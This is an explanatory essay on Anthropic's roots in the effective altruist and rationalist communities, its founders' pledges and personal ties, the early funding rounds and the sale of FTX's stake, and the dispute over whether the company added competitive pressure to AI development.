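# Anthropic's origins in the AI safety community, and whether founding it added competitive pressure

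## Anthropic, the communities around it and the questions in dispute

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that trains and sells the Claude models. The siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, now its chief executive and president, founded it in 2021 with colleagues who had also left OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT. Its strongest models in late 2026 are Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations working in those fields must apply for access to Mythos.

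Ten days later the company sold shares to the public for the first time, raising $81 billion from 980 million shares at $83 each. It was the largest such sale on record, according to the Associated Press story that Marketplace ran as *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026). The Associated Press put the company's value at the end of that day at about $1.75 trillion, while Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, put it at $1.3 trillion based on the same closing price. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September, and its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, roughly 13.5 times its revenue in the same months of 2025, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*.

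In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it lists, Anthropic told investors that it is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profit. Its purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. Anthropic also warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a passage Nolan highlighted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Such worries predate the company and come from a fairly small set of people.

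### The communities

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort. Its members compare causes by their importance, tractability (whether extra work would make a difference) and neglectedness (how few people already work on them). Some members sign the Giving What We Can pledge, a public promise to give at least 10% of their income to effective charities. The method also leads to causes other than AI, and a committed effective altruist need not have any view about AI. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that developed alongside the movement, recommends groups that hand out malaria medicines, bed nets and vaccines.

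Effective altruists came to see AI as a priority through an expected-value calculation. If advanced AI has even a 1% chance of killing everyone, the expected toll among the world's 8.2 billion people is 82 million deaths, more than a century of malaria deaths at about 600,000 a year. In the early 2010s only a handful of people worked on the problem full time, so each additional researcher or dollar seemed likely to achieve a lot. But no one can measure the probability of extinction, and the same method gives a quite different ranking if that probability is one in a million, or if no one knew what useful work would look like. Still, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, AI safety would probably not exist in its current form if effective altruists had not judged it important, tractable and neglected.

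The rationalist community is the network around LessWrong, a forum concerned with reasoning well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who started the forum in 2009, had already spent years arguing that a machine cleverer than its makers might kill them, so the subject was there from the beginning. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the argument to a wider public with his book *Superintelligence* in 2014. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic's long statement of why it exists, gives a short version of the argument. It compares people who build a system more competent than human experts to a chess novice who cannot spot a grandmaster's bad moves. If the system's goals conflict with theirs, they may not find out in time.

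This argument needs no evidence from existing machines, which is largely why these circles took it up so early. It was as strong or as weak in 2009, when AI systems could do very little, as it is now. Sceptics could fairly reply that no experiment bore on it. An experimental result changed matters for some of the future founders. In 2019 several of them worked out "scaling laws", which describe how a model improves predictably as its makers enlarge it and train it on more data. By then, the computation going into the largest models was growing about tenfold a year. Anyone who accepted both findings had reason to expect very capable systems soon, and Anthropic wrote in its statement that the upheaval could start "perhaps in the coming decade". The same team led the work on GPT-3, the OpenAI model that Anthropic calls arguably the first modern large language model.

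Much of the philanthropic money for AI safety came from Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The grant-maker began by giving away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded both Open Philanthropy and GiveWell, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei. According to Transformer, Open Philanthropy was funding AI safety work before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. It has since conceded that it holds "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and has asked other donors to correct its blind spots.

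"Safety community" is a convenient name for the overlapping set of effective altruists, rationalists and researchers who work on reducing AI risk or fund that work. Many rationalists are not effective altruists, most causes effective altruists support are unrelated to computers, and some AI risk researchers want neither label. The Amodeis have publicly distanced themselves from effective altruism, but not from concern about AI's risks.

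### The main dates

- **Late 2020.** Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice-president of research, leaves the company, and a group of colleagues leave around the same time.
- **2021.** The group founds Anthropic. The EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, gives May as the month, but its source is a message of 28 May in which Daniela Amodei announced what the team had "been working on this year", so the work had begun earlier. The first funding round brings in $124 million, with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a long-standing donor to work on AI risk, as lead investor.
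- **Spring 2022.** Anthropic raises a second and much larger round, most of it from the circle around the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In the same season it trains the first version of Claude, which it keeps for research.
- **November 2022.** FTX goes bankrupt. On 30 November OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **March 2023.** Anthropic releases Claude to the public. The date is a little soft, since the company wrote on 8 March that it had already begun deploying the model.
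- **September 2023.** Anthropic announces the Long-Term Benefit Trust.
- **19 November 2026.** Its shares begin trading in New York.

### Two questions

People usually argue about one of two questions in this history. The first is where Anthropic's people and money came from, particularly how much of each the safety community supplied. The second is whether the company's existence made its rivals move faster.

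The second question uses two terms that need defining. A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level of its time. Competitive pressure is the push that one developer's existence or actions give others to train or release models sooner, or with less care. A new competitor could in principle cause one of these effects without the other. Anthropic is also under competitive pressure itself. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) took Anthropic to be telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it can get AI to help build better AI.

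The hardest part of the dispute is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if Anthropic had not been founded. OpenAI and Google would still exist, and Anthropic's founders might have stayed at OpenAI and made it faster or more careful, or gone to universities and trained no large models. To say that Anthropic sped up the race is to claim that AI development has moved faster than it would have in the likeliest of these alternatives. People who disagree about the alternatives will therefore disagree about Anthropic's effect, even if they agree on every fact about the company.

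Showing that Anthropic's founders came from the AI safety community would not settle whether founding it added competitive pressure, because that depends on what other companies did. People who sincerely fear a technology can still hasten it, as an episode from the founders' time at OpenAI shows. *Anthropic’s leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, a critical history on the EA Forum, quotes a reporter's account of a safety project that Dario Amodei oversaw there, in line with what Bostrom's book had suggested. In 2017 one of his teams began testing a way to align AI systems with human preferences, first by teaching a simulated figure to do backflips. Amodei then wanted a language model good enough to hold a real conversation about human values. None existed, so he and other safety researchers trained progressively larger ones.

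Reinforcement learning from human feedback also turned out to have commercial value. Anthropic has acknowledged that the safety community often debates whether developing it was "really" safety research, and says it was. Both sides can agree about what the researchers intended.

A tie to the community also does not predict which side a person takes. When Anthropic published its core views on AI safety in March 2023, some of the sharpest doubts came from the forums where its founders had friends. On LessWrong, a reply to *Anthropic's core views on AI safety* called the company's outlook cogent and traced the most important disagreements to one question: "how likely is this to accelerate race dynamics and how bad is that?" On the EA Forum, a commenter on *Anthropic core views on AI safety* asked what the point of releasing Claude was, since the only effect seemed to be a stronger arms race.

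Anthropic had acknowledged this danger, but argued that safety research needs large models, because some methods work only on them and the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level. It wrote that this created a "difficult trade-off". Safety-minded work at the frontier might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind everyone else's. Matuschak, in his notes on the statement, found this unpersuasive. He objected that Anthropic did not discuss the enormous incentives to accelerate that its founders, funders and staff would all face, or how its actions would affect other labs. The second objection seems to me the stronger one in principle, because a company can describe a trade-off accurately and still have no estimate of how large the risk on either side is.

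The first question still bears on the second in one way. If the community's money and people were essential to Anthropic, the community shares the credit or blame for whatever the company later caused. The size of that effect is a separate question.

### What the evidence can show

No one can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had not been founded in 2021, so the evidence on both questions is indirect, and it is easy to draw too strong a conclusion from any one piece of it.

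Personal records such as pledges, old blog posts, job histories and conference lists are public, and many predate the company. They are good evidence of affiliation but poor evidence of motive. Transformer reported that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined. That is a real difference between the companies, but three of the registrants were recruiters, who may have signed up to hire people, and the whole group was a small share of a company that employed 5,300 by September.

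Funding announcements and court records show who paid, when, and sometimes how much, but rarely what an investor expected to happen. For example, the investors in Anthropic's first round included Tallinn and Moskovitz, both major donors to AI safety, but also Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who does not belong to the safety community in the same sense. Announcements also can't show whether someone else would have paid. One EA Forum commenter doubted that Anthropic released Claude to pay for research, given how much funding it could get anyway. Another answered that the release came about two months after the collapse of FTX, Anthropic's biggest funder.

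A company's legal filings deserve more trust than its blog posts because it can be sued over false statements in the filings. Readers can learn from the filings who holds power in the company, but not how those people will use it.

Testimony is the richest material and the least reliable. Anthropic has an interest in how its founding is described, and it published its 2023 statement in the month it released its first product. Its critics have commitments as well. According to a summary posted in the EA Forum thread *What could be more topical on the EAF*, one critic holds that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier. That is hard to check without knowing what the leaders said. Some of the journalism is also close to the subject. Transformer, for example, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.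 This is no reason to dismiss its reporting, which is often critical, but agreement among several such sources is weaker evidence than agreement among independent ones.

Economists and philosophers have also built formal models of technology races. These show how an extra competitor would affect a race under stated assumptions, but not whether those assumptions held when Anthropic was founded in 2021.

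The release dates are almost undisputed. Anthropic had a working Claude in the spring of 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude to the public the following March. These dates fit three explanations equally well. Anthropic's restraint may have given the world some extra months, OpenAI may have hurried because it had heard what Anthropic was holding, or neither company's choices may have affected the other's. Choosing among these explanations requires evidence of what people at each company knew about the other and when they knew it.

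## Pledges, posts and job histories of the founders and early staff

The oldest personal records are the hardest to dismiss, because a graduate student who explained his charitable giving in 2010 could not have been thinking about how it would look to a company's investors.

The ties between Anthropic's people and the AI safety community differ in their value as evidence. A tie is self-declared if the person has publicly taken the effective altruist label or signed the Giving What We Can pledge. It is organisational if they have worked for, advised or written for one of the community's institutions, and personal if it comes through a marriage, a family or a shared house. Self-declared ties are the best evidence of what someone believed at the time. Personal ties show who was talking to whom, but don't prove that they shared any beliefs.

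There are two fairly full public lists of these ties, one by Transformer and one by a pseudonymous EA Forum user. "None named" in the table means that no tie of that kind appears in either list or in any other account quoted below, though one may still exist.

| Person | Role at Anthropic | Self-declared | Organisational | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Co-founder, chief executive | Pledge | Adviser to Open Philanthropy; guest post for GiveWell | Shared a house with Karnofsky and Christiano |
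| Daniela Amodei | Co-founder, president | 2017 wedding page; rejected the label in 2025 | Seat on GiveWell's board, according to a forum user | Married to Karnofsky |
| Jack Clark | Co-founder | Pledge | None named | None named |
| Tom Brown, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Christopher Olah | Co-founders | None named | None named | None named |
| Ben Mann | Staff member since the founding; co-founder by some counts | 2019 blog post | None named | None named |
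| Amanda Askell | Early employee | Pledge; her own web page | Guest on the 80,000 Hours podcast | Former wife of William MacAskill |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Board member in 2023 | None named | Open Philanthropy programme officer | None named |
| Holden Karnofsky | Employee since January 2025 | 2017 wedding page | Co-founder of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy | Married to Daniela Amodei |
| Joe Carlsmith | Employee since November 2025 | None named | Open Philanthropy staff, 2019 to 2025 | None named |

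### The founders

Among the founders and early staff, Dario Amodei has the longest public record. In June 2010, while he was studying physics at Princeton, GiveWell invited him to explain on its blog how he had picked a charity. In the post, *My donation for 2009*, he wrote that he had been giving to projects in poor countries since 2006 and had found GiveWell in 2008 through a link on an economics blog. He had since given $10,000 through its pledge fund, all of it to VillageReach, which improves the logistics of child vaccination.

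Amodei compared charities much as an effective altruist would today. GiveWell estimated that averting one infant death through VillageReach cost about $545, and that averting a death through his other candidate, Stop TB, cost roughly $150 to $750. Amodei thought an adult's death was perhaps two or three times as bad as an infant's, so Stop TB, whose tuberculosis treatment mainly helps adults, looked more cost-effective by these estimates. He still chose VillageReach's vaccines, because he could follow them from delivery to the clinic's refrigerator to the injection, whereas Stop TB gave its drugs to governments and he could not see what happened next. He also wanted other charities to notice that careful execution attracts money.

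By June 2010, two of the people who built the movement were debating Amodei's moral weights in the comments under his post. Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who co-founded Giving What We Can, objected that a child who survives goes on to live all the years an adult would have had left, and more. Holden Karnofsky defended Amodei's weighting with figures from the Global Burden of Disease study.

An EA Forum commenter has since pointed out that $10,000 was probably well over a tenth of a graduate student's income. That makes the gift a costly signal, one that shows intent credibly because it costs the giver something. But it is a signal about global health, and the post mentions neither AI nor the phrase "effective altruism".

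*Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*, a pseudonymous EA Forum post of March 2025, reports that Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge. It also quotes Daniela Amodei saying on a podcast that her brother was "a very early GiveWell fan" from 2007 or 2008, which fits his own account. In December 2012 GiveWell (2012) published notes of a conversation among eight people, including Amodei, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later became one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. By March 2017 Amodei and Christiano both worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Open Philanthropy (2017) disclosed this when it made a grant to OpenAI.

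Daniela Amodei spent most of her career outside the movement. In an interview at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), she described working on Capitol Hill, on a political campaign and at the payments company Stripe before OpenAI. Her best-known tie to the movement is her marriage to Karnofsky. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* that the couple lived with her brother while they were engaged.

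EA Forum users found two more items on her record. One found the couple's 2017 wedding page, which includes the line "We are both excited about effective altruism". Another read GiveWell's public board records and reported that she takes an active part on its board and evaluates its chief executive. If that is right, the board seat matters more than the marriage, because she chose to do that work for one of the movement's central institutions.

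There is little on Jack Clark beyond Transformer's listing him among the Anthropic staff who have publicly signed the pledge. The two lists include nothing specific to Tom Brown, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish or Christopher Olah, only the promise all seven co-founders made to give away 80% of their wealth. This lack of detail is weak evidence that the four had no ties, because people who compile such lists want striking examples and have little reason to search hard for a quiet founder's old blog comments. Still, critics trying to prove the connection have had good reason to name these four if they could, and they have built their case on other people.

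Ben Mann's place among the founders is in doubt. On the cover of its *Form S-1* (2026), Anthropic refers to the Amodeis "together with our five other co-founders", which makes seven. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, found that the seven, who do not include Mann, hold nearly identical stakes of about 240 million shares each.

Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, reviewed how the company has described Mann, who helped develop GPT-3 at OpenAI and left with the group that started Anthropic. In a footnote to its prospectus, Anthropic wrote that he is "often referred to as a co-founder" and has been with the company since its founding in January 2021, but that its other references to co-founders exclude him. Twelve days before the filing, the company called him "cofounder Ben Mann" when it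 opened an office in Singapore. But Dario Amodei had counted seven co-founders at an event in 2024, and a company video that December also featured seven.

Journalists and interviewers have mostly counted him as a co-founder. Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* did so in a 2023 feature, which an EA Forum user excerpted in *Linkpost NY Times feature on Anthropic*. The host of a July 2025 interview, transcribed as *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025), did the same. After the filing, an Anthropic spokesperson told the *San Francisco Standard* that it was "still fair" to call him a co-founder.

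Whether Mann counts as a founder matters here because he made the plainest declaration of anyone in the group. In 2019, about two years before Anthropic began, he published a blog post entitled "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist", as Transformer reported. The "now" suggests a recent change of mind. Four of eight founders have at some time declared a tie to effective altruism if Mann is included, and three of seven if he is not. The proportion barely changes, but the official list leaves out the only founder known to have written a post explaining why he took the label. Nothing suggests that his views were the reason, since the spokesperson said his role had not changed and he still co-leads Anthropic Labs, the company's experimental arm.

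### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

Several of these people had worked together on the governance of a frontier lab four years before Anthropic existed. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a non-profit, at $10 million a year for three years. Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy wrote that it expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money.

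Open Philanthropy wanted influence, so it sought to be close to the few companies and laboratories that were both explicitly trying to build transformative AI and advancing the state of the art with leading researchers. Transformative AI meant AI that would change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. Only OpenAI and Google's DeepMind seemed to fit well. Open Philanthropy thought that if such AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than groups that worked only on reducing risk. So by 2017 the community's largest funder already accepted that safety-minded people should seek a place at the frontier, and was paying for one at a lab run by others.

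Open Philanthropy published its conflicts of interest in the OpenAI grant. It had judged OpenAI and DeepMind to be the leading candidates largely on the advice of its technical advisers. Two of those advisers, Dario Amodei and Christiano, were OpenAI researchers who shared a house with Karnofsky. Karnofsky was about to take the board seat and was engaged to Amodei's sister. OpenAI's staff also reviewed the write-up before it appeared. These facts don't show that the advice was wrong, and few people would now dispute that OpenAI was a leading lab, but they do mean that the grant cannot count as an independent endorsement of the people involved.

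OpenAI had made the first approach, asking about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy had come back with the larger proposal. A commenter in the EA Forum thread *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* remembered Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, as relaxed and welcoming about the arrangement rather than intent on closing a deal. Another critic on the forum noted that the Amodei siblings rose to vice-president level at OpenAI after the grant. The timing is suggestive, but OpenAI was growing fast, and no one has produced evidence that the grant contributed to their promotions.

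The effect of Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board is also unclear. He held it from 2017 to 2021, Mathews and Goldman reported, so he was on the board when his wife and brother-in-law left to start a rival. In a podcast interview quoted in *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs*, he said the seat was meant to help with OpenAI's governance "at a crucial early time", and he acknowledged that some people think OpenAI has been bad for the world. One commenter on the board seat cautioned that it is hard to show what any single director changed.

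### Early staff and later arrivals

Amanda Askell, a philosopher who now works on Claude's character, has the fullest record among the early employees. She wrote on her web page, *About Me*, that she had "been involved in effective altruism since around 2010" and belonged to Giving What We Can. According to the candour post, she was the 67th person to sign the pledge. Her former husband is William MacAskill, the philosopher who co-founded Giving What We Can. Her doctoral thesis was on infinite ethics, the problem of comparing outcomes that contain infinite amounts of value, and she worked on AI safety in OpenAI's policy team before joining Anthropic. In an interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of the movement, she also discussed what effective altruism was doing wrong.

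The evidence about everyone else who joined early is mostly impressionistic. In 2023 Roose saw staff who wore clothing from effective altruism conferences and talked about "x-risk", short for existential risk. He also noted that Luke Muehlhauser, a senior programme officer at Open Philanthropy, sat on Anthropic's board. An Anthropic employee, writing under a pseudonym on the EA Forum in 2025, identified as an effective altruist and reported knowing many colleagues who did too. The employee called the company "vastly more EA-flavored than almost any other large company" but vastly less so than the movement's own organisations. This is probably the best single description available, since the employee had no obvious reason to exaggerate in either direction.

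Rationalist ties are harder to trace than effective altruist ones. The rationalist community has no pledge, and many people on LessWrong write under pseudonyms. A founder could have read the forum daily for a decade without leaving any evidence a journalist could find. The public record therefore probably understates rationalist influence more than effective altruist influence.

Recruitment is another gap in the evidence. 80,000 Hours runs a job board as well as its podcast, and critics on the EA Forum have demanded that it stop listing Anthropic's vacancies. The pseudonymous employee agreed that when the movement causes someone to join Anthropic, the effect is "straightforwardly good for Anthropic". Both sides think the channel matters, but job listings don't show how many people came through it.

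The best-documented arrivals came late, including Karnofsky, who joined in January 2025, when investors valued Anthropic at $60 billion. The company did not announce the hire, and Mathews and Goldman learned that he was working on the Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties Anthropic's safeguards to how dangerous its models become. He reported to Jared Kaplan, one of the four co-founders with no tie on either list. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, discloses in its profile *Holden Karnofsky* that he has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife.

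Joe Carlsmith followed in November 2025, after almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, to help design Claude's character and the written principles behind it. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* explains his reasons at length and gives his views on whether people worried about AI safety should work at frontier companies at all. Karnofsky has argued publicly that for many of them a company like Anthropic is the best place to be. These moves show that people continued to move between the community and the company, but they are not evidence about its origins, because by then Anthropic was rich, well known and an obvious destination for anyone in the field.

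### The 2025 dispute over candour

In March 2025 *Wired* published a feature on Anthropic that discussed its links to effective altruism. Daniela Amodei replied, "I'm not the expert on effective altruism", and said she did not identify with the terminology, which she called "a bit of an outdated term". Askell said she had met effective altruists at the company but that "it's not a theme of the organization or anything".

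The candour post, published under the name burner2, appeared on 30 March. Its title was a play on the OpenAI board's complaint in 2023 that Altman had not been "consistently candid". Burner2 objected that readers would come away thinking the ties to effective altruism were slight. The Amodeis did not have to call themselves effective altruists, in burner2's view, but the company could have said that many of its people were motivated by the movement's principles. Burner2 also asked why anyone should believe Anthropic on matters outsiders cannot check if it was evasive about something anyone could look up.

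One defender, answering the list item by item, argued that a past pledge doesn't make someone an effective altruist now, and that many early signatories no longer think of themselves as one. The 46th, for instance, had said that the movement became too stupid for him years ago. That is a fair point about pledges, but the defender was wrong to put Dario Amodei's shared house and advisory role more than ten years in the past. Open Philanthropy's disclosure places Amodei in both in March 2017, eight years before the *Wired* feature. Daniela Amodei's marriage was also still current.

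Others argued that the disputed remarks were 44 words long and that the journalist had described Karnofsky's role in the movement immediately after quoting Daniela Amodei, so anyone who read the whole article would have seen the connection. Burner2 replied that the journalist had supplied that information, while the executives had played it down. Another commenter, who was sympathetic to the criticism, thought the title overreached because one off-the-cuff answer does not show a pattern.

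The most persuasive explanation for the remarks is that the effective altruist label had become a liability. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest donors, and the exchange's collapse in 2022 exposed a huge fraud. A year later OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman, and many people in the industry blamed effective altruism for that too, though some who followed the episode closely thought they were wrong. Ozzie Gooen wrote on the EA Forum that he had heard several reports of people losing out on AI policy jobs because of their history in the movement. He also described hostility to it at OpenAI and at major venture capital firms.

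This kind of explanation accounts for the remarks but does not make them accurate. The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda publicly kept the EA label during the same argument over people who called themselves merely "EA adjacent", though he did not have to answer for a company with customers and investors. *Neel Nanda's quick takes* separated the fraud from the idea of thinking carefully about how to do good. One commenter thought executives should avoid tying a private firm to any social movement and should deflect the question without saying anything false.

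Two of Daniela Amodei's three statements can't be checked. Only she can say whether she identifies with a term, and "outdated" is a matter of opinion, though an odd one about a movement whose institutions were still growing. Her third statement, "I'm not the expert", may be literally defensible and still leave a false impression. A commenter rightly objected that being married to an expert does not make you one, but Amodei had also written about her enthusiasm for the movement in 2017 and, if the forum user read the board records correctly, helped to oversee GiveWell.

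Askell's remark holds up better. It was about the organisation, she has never hidden her own involvement in effective altruism, and she may well have been right by headcount. The disagreement was partly about which people count, since effective altruists could be a small minority of the staff and still be heavily represented among those who founded the company and shaped its policies.

Commenters disagreed about whether the search had gone too far, especially in using the wedding page. A recruiter for the movement's organisations said several candidates had turned down leadership jobs because they did not want the forum picking over their private lives. Others answered that someone with that much influence over AI should expect questions about her public statements, and that a wedding website is hardly private.

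In a later magazine profile, Daniela Amodei compared her position to that of someone who shares parts of a political ideology without belonging to a party. One forum commenter found this more accurate than the *Wired* remarks but thought mockery had forced the change, and another attributed the change to protecting the company's reputation after FTX. Some of the company's fiercest opponents also come from effective altruism, and one commenter wanted the movement's conferences to turn Anthropic away.

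Since 2022, a prudent executive would deny the label whether or not it applied, so a denial is weak evidence. Declarations from before then are better evidence, although the label was an advantage in some circles at the time. The graduate student's $10,000 is better still, because he gained little from it.

### Staff with no recorded ties

Everyone who has listed Anthropic's ties to the AI safety community was looking for them. No one has listed the early employees who had no such ties and joined for the research, the salary or the colleagues. Nobody can say what share of the 2021 staff had ties without a roster and some account of each person's background.

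The later figures are not much help. Transformer estimated, without a count, that "dozens, if not hundreds" of other employees had almost certainly signed the Giving What We Can pledge. Even 500 signatories would be less than a tenth of the staff by September 2026. But not signing proves little. Karnofsky wrote on LessWrong in 2026 that many Anthropic employees "are socially integrated into the AI safety community", a much looser tie that leaves few records. According to a forum commenter, Open Philanthropy also stopped publishing relationship disclosures by default in August 2017, five months after the OpenAI grant, so the period when Anthropic began lacks the detail available for 2017.

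The ties also don't distinguish the people who left OpenAI from those who stayed. Dario Amodei, Christiano and Askell all had links to the community while they worked there, and the community's main funder had a seat on the board. Roose saw some trace of effective altruism's influence at all the major AI labs and wrote that many had believers on staff. If such ties were enough to make someone start a competitor, many more people would have started one.

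## Funding announcements and court records on the early investors

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a rival, and they needed a great deal of computing power before they had anything to sell. To pay for it, the company raised $704 million in two rounds, in 2021 and 2022. Most of the investors it named had ties to the safety community.

### The two rounds

On 28 May 2021 Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million in a Series A, typically a start-up's first large round of outside investment. Jaan Tallinn led the round, and Anthropic also named James McClave, Dustin Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and Eric Schmidt as investors. It planned to spend the money on computationally intensive research aimed at large AI systems that people could steer and interpret. Dario Amodei said the company expected to concentrate on research "in the immediate term". He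 also spoke of deploying its systems in the same statement, so a careful investor could not have taken Anthropic for a research institute, whatever they heard in private about releases.

In April 2022 Anthropic, by then about 40 people, announced a $580 million Series B. Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX led the round, and two of his colleagues and three of the Series A investors also took part.

| Backer | Series A | Series B | Who they were | Tie to the safety community |
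|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | Lead | Yes | Co-founder of Skype, early investor in DeepMind | Long-standing donor; co-founder of the Future of Life Institute |
| Dustin Moskovitz | Yes | Not named | Co-founder of Facebook | Main funder, with Cari Tuna, of Open Philanthropy |
| Center for Emerging Risk Research | Yes | Yes | Grant-making non-profit, now called Polaris Ventures | Funds work on long-term risks from new technology |
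| James McClave | Yes | Yes | Private investor | Unknown |
| Eric Schmidt | Yes | Not named | Former chief executive of Google | None of the same kind |
| Sam Bankman-Fried | Not named | Lead | Founder of FTX | One of effective altruism's largest donors |
| Caroline Ellison | Not named | Yes | Executive at Alameda Research, FTX's trading affiliate | Effective altruist |
| Nishad Singh | Not named | Yes | Senior engineer at FTX | Effective altruist |

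Anthropic did not publish what each investor paid, so outsiders can't say how much of the Series A came from the safety community. Tallinn might have supplied most of the $124 million or a quarter of it. The exception is FTX, which put in $500 million, or 86% of the Series B and 71% of the two rounds combined.

The figures vary between accounts. CryptoSlate's *FTX secures court approval to sell 8% Anthropic stake* put the FTX investment at approximately $530 million, which would raise FTX's share of the two rounds to 75%. According to Forbes' *Investing Superstar Yasmin Razavi Turned A $75 Million Check* (2026), Dario Amodei quickly raised $1.1 billion from billionaires, about $400 million more than the two announcements combined. A $300 million investment by Google around the start of 2023 may account for part of the gap.

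### The FTX stake in bankruptcy

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and John J. Ray III, a restructuring executive, took over from Bankman-Fried. Ray had to turn FTX's assets into cash to repay its customers and other creditors. FTX's *Disclosure Statement for Debtors' Joint Chapter 11 Plan of Reorganization* (2024), written for creditors voting on the repayment plan, lists the sales up to that point. Many of Bankman-Fried's purchases had turned out badly. FTX had spent over $1 billion in cash on four businesses. Ray's team sold one for $49.2 million, and the top final bid for another was $1 million.

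On 2 February 2024 FTX asked the court for permission to sell its Anthropic shares. The Block's *FTX seeks permission to speedily sell 8% stake in Anthropic* put the holding at 7.84%. Judge John Dorsey agreed on 22 February, according to Bloomberg's *FTX Cash Pile of $6.4 Billion Set to Jump* (2024). On 22 March FTX signed an agreement to sell 29,465,891 shares for about $884.1 million, or $30 each. The sale closed on 8 April, and as part of it FTX arranged to release its legal claims against Anthropic.

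The $884 million that many articles give as the proceeds therefore covers only about two-thirds of the stake. BeInCrypto reported that FTX agreed to sell the rest for $452.2 million in a court filing of 31 May. Bitcoinist's *FTX offloads Anthropic shares in $450 million sale* reported that the price was again $30 a share, for 15 million shares. In total, FTX received about $1.34 billion, about $836 million more than it had paid.

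FTX told creditors that the March price of $30 a share was over 267% above the original price, which appears to be an error. If FTX paid $500 million for its roughly 44.5 million shares, each cost about $11.23, and $30 is 2.67 times that, a premium of 167%. A premium of 267% would mean that FTX had paid only about $364 million for the whole stake, which no other account supports.

The largest buyer in the first sale of FTX's Anthropic shares was ATIC Third International Investment Company, an investor with links to the Abu Dhabi government, which took 16 million shares for nearly $500 million. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* reported that the trading firm Jane Street agreed to buy nearly $100 million worth, and funds managed by Fidelity over $44 million. G Squared, a venture capital fund, was the largest buyer in the second sale. Within about two years, the largest early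 stake from the effective altruist world had therefore passed to investors with ordinary financial motives. According to Tallinn, the shares FTX bought were non-voting.

Some FTX customers objected to the sale, citing evidence from Bankman-Fried's criminal trial to argue that he had bought the shares with misappropriated money. FTX reached a compromise that let the sale go ahead and left the customers free to press a claim later, CryptoSlate reported. If those customers were right, Anthropic's largest early funders were the depositors of a cryptocurrency exchange, who did not know they were paying for AI research. Bankman-Fried belonged to the movement and chose the investment, so the decision came from the community in a loose sense, but it is harder to say that the money did.

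Sources also disagree about when FTX invested. The Block dated the purchase to October 2021, and Bloomberg to 2021, while CryptoSlate dated it to April 2022, the month of Anthropic's announcement. Bankman-Fried might have committed the money in the autumn and Anthropic announced it in the spring, but the published accounts don't settle this. The dates matter because Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. Money that arrived in October could have paid for the computing, while money that arrived in late April probably came too late for much of it. Even so, a firm promise of $500 million before then would have let the company spend its Series A faster.

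### Why half a percent can matter

Anthropic had raised roughly $141 billion when it filed to go public in October 2026. The two early rounds make up about 0.5% of that, and FTX's $500 million about 0.35%. Taken alone, these small shares could be used to play down the safety community's part in Anthropic.

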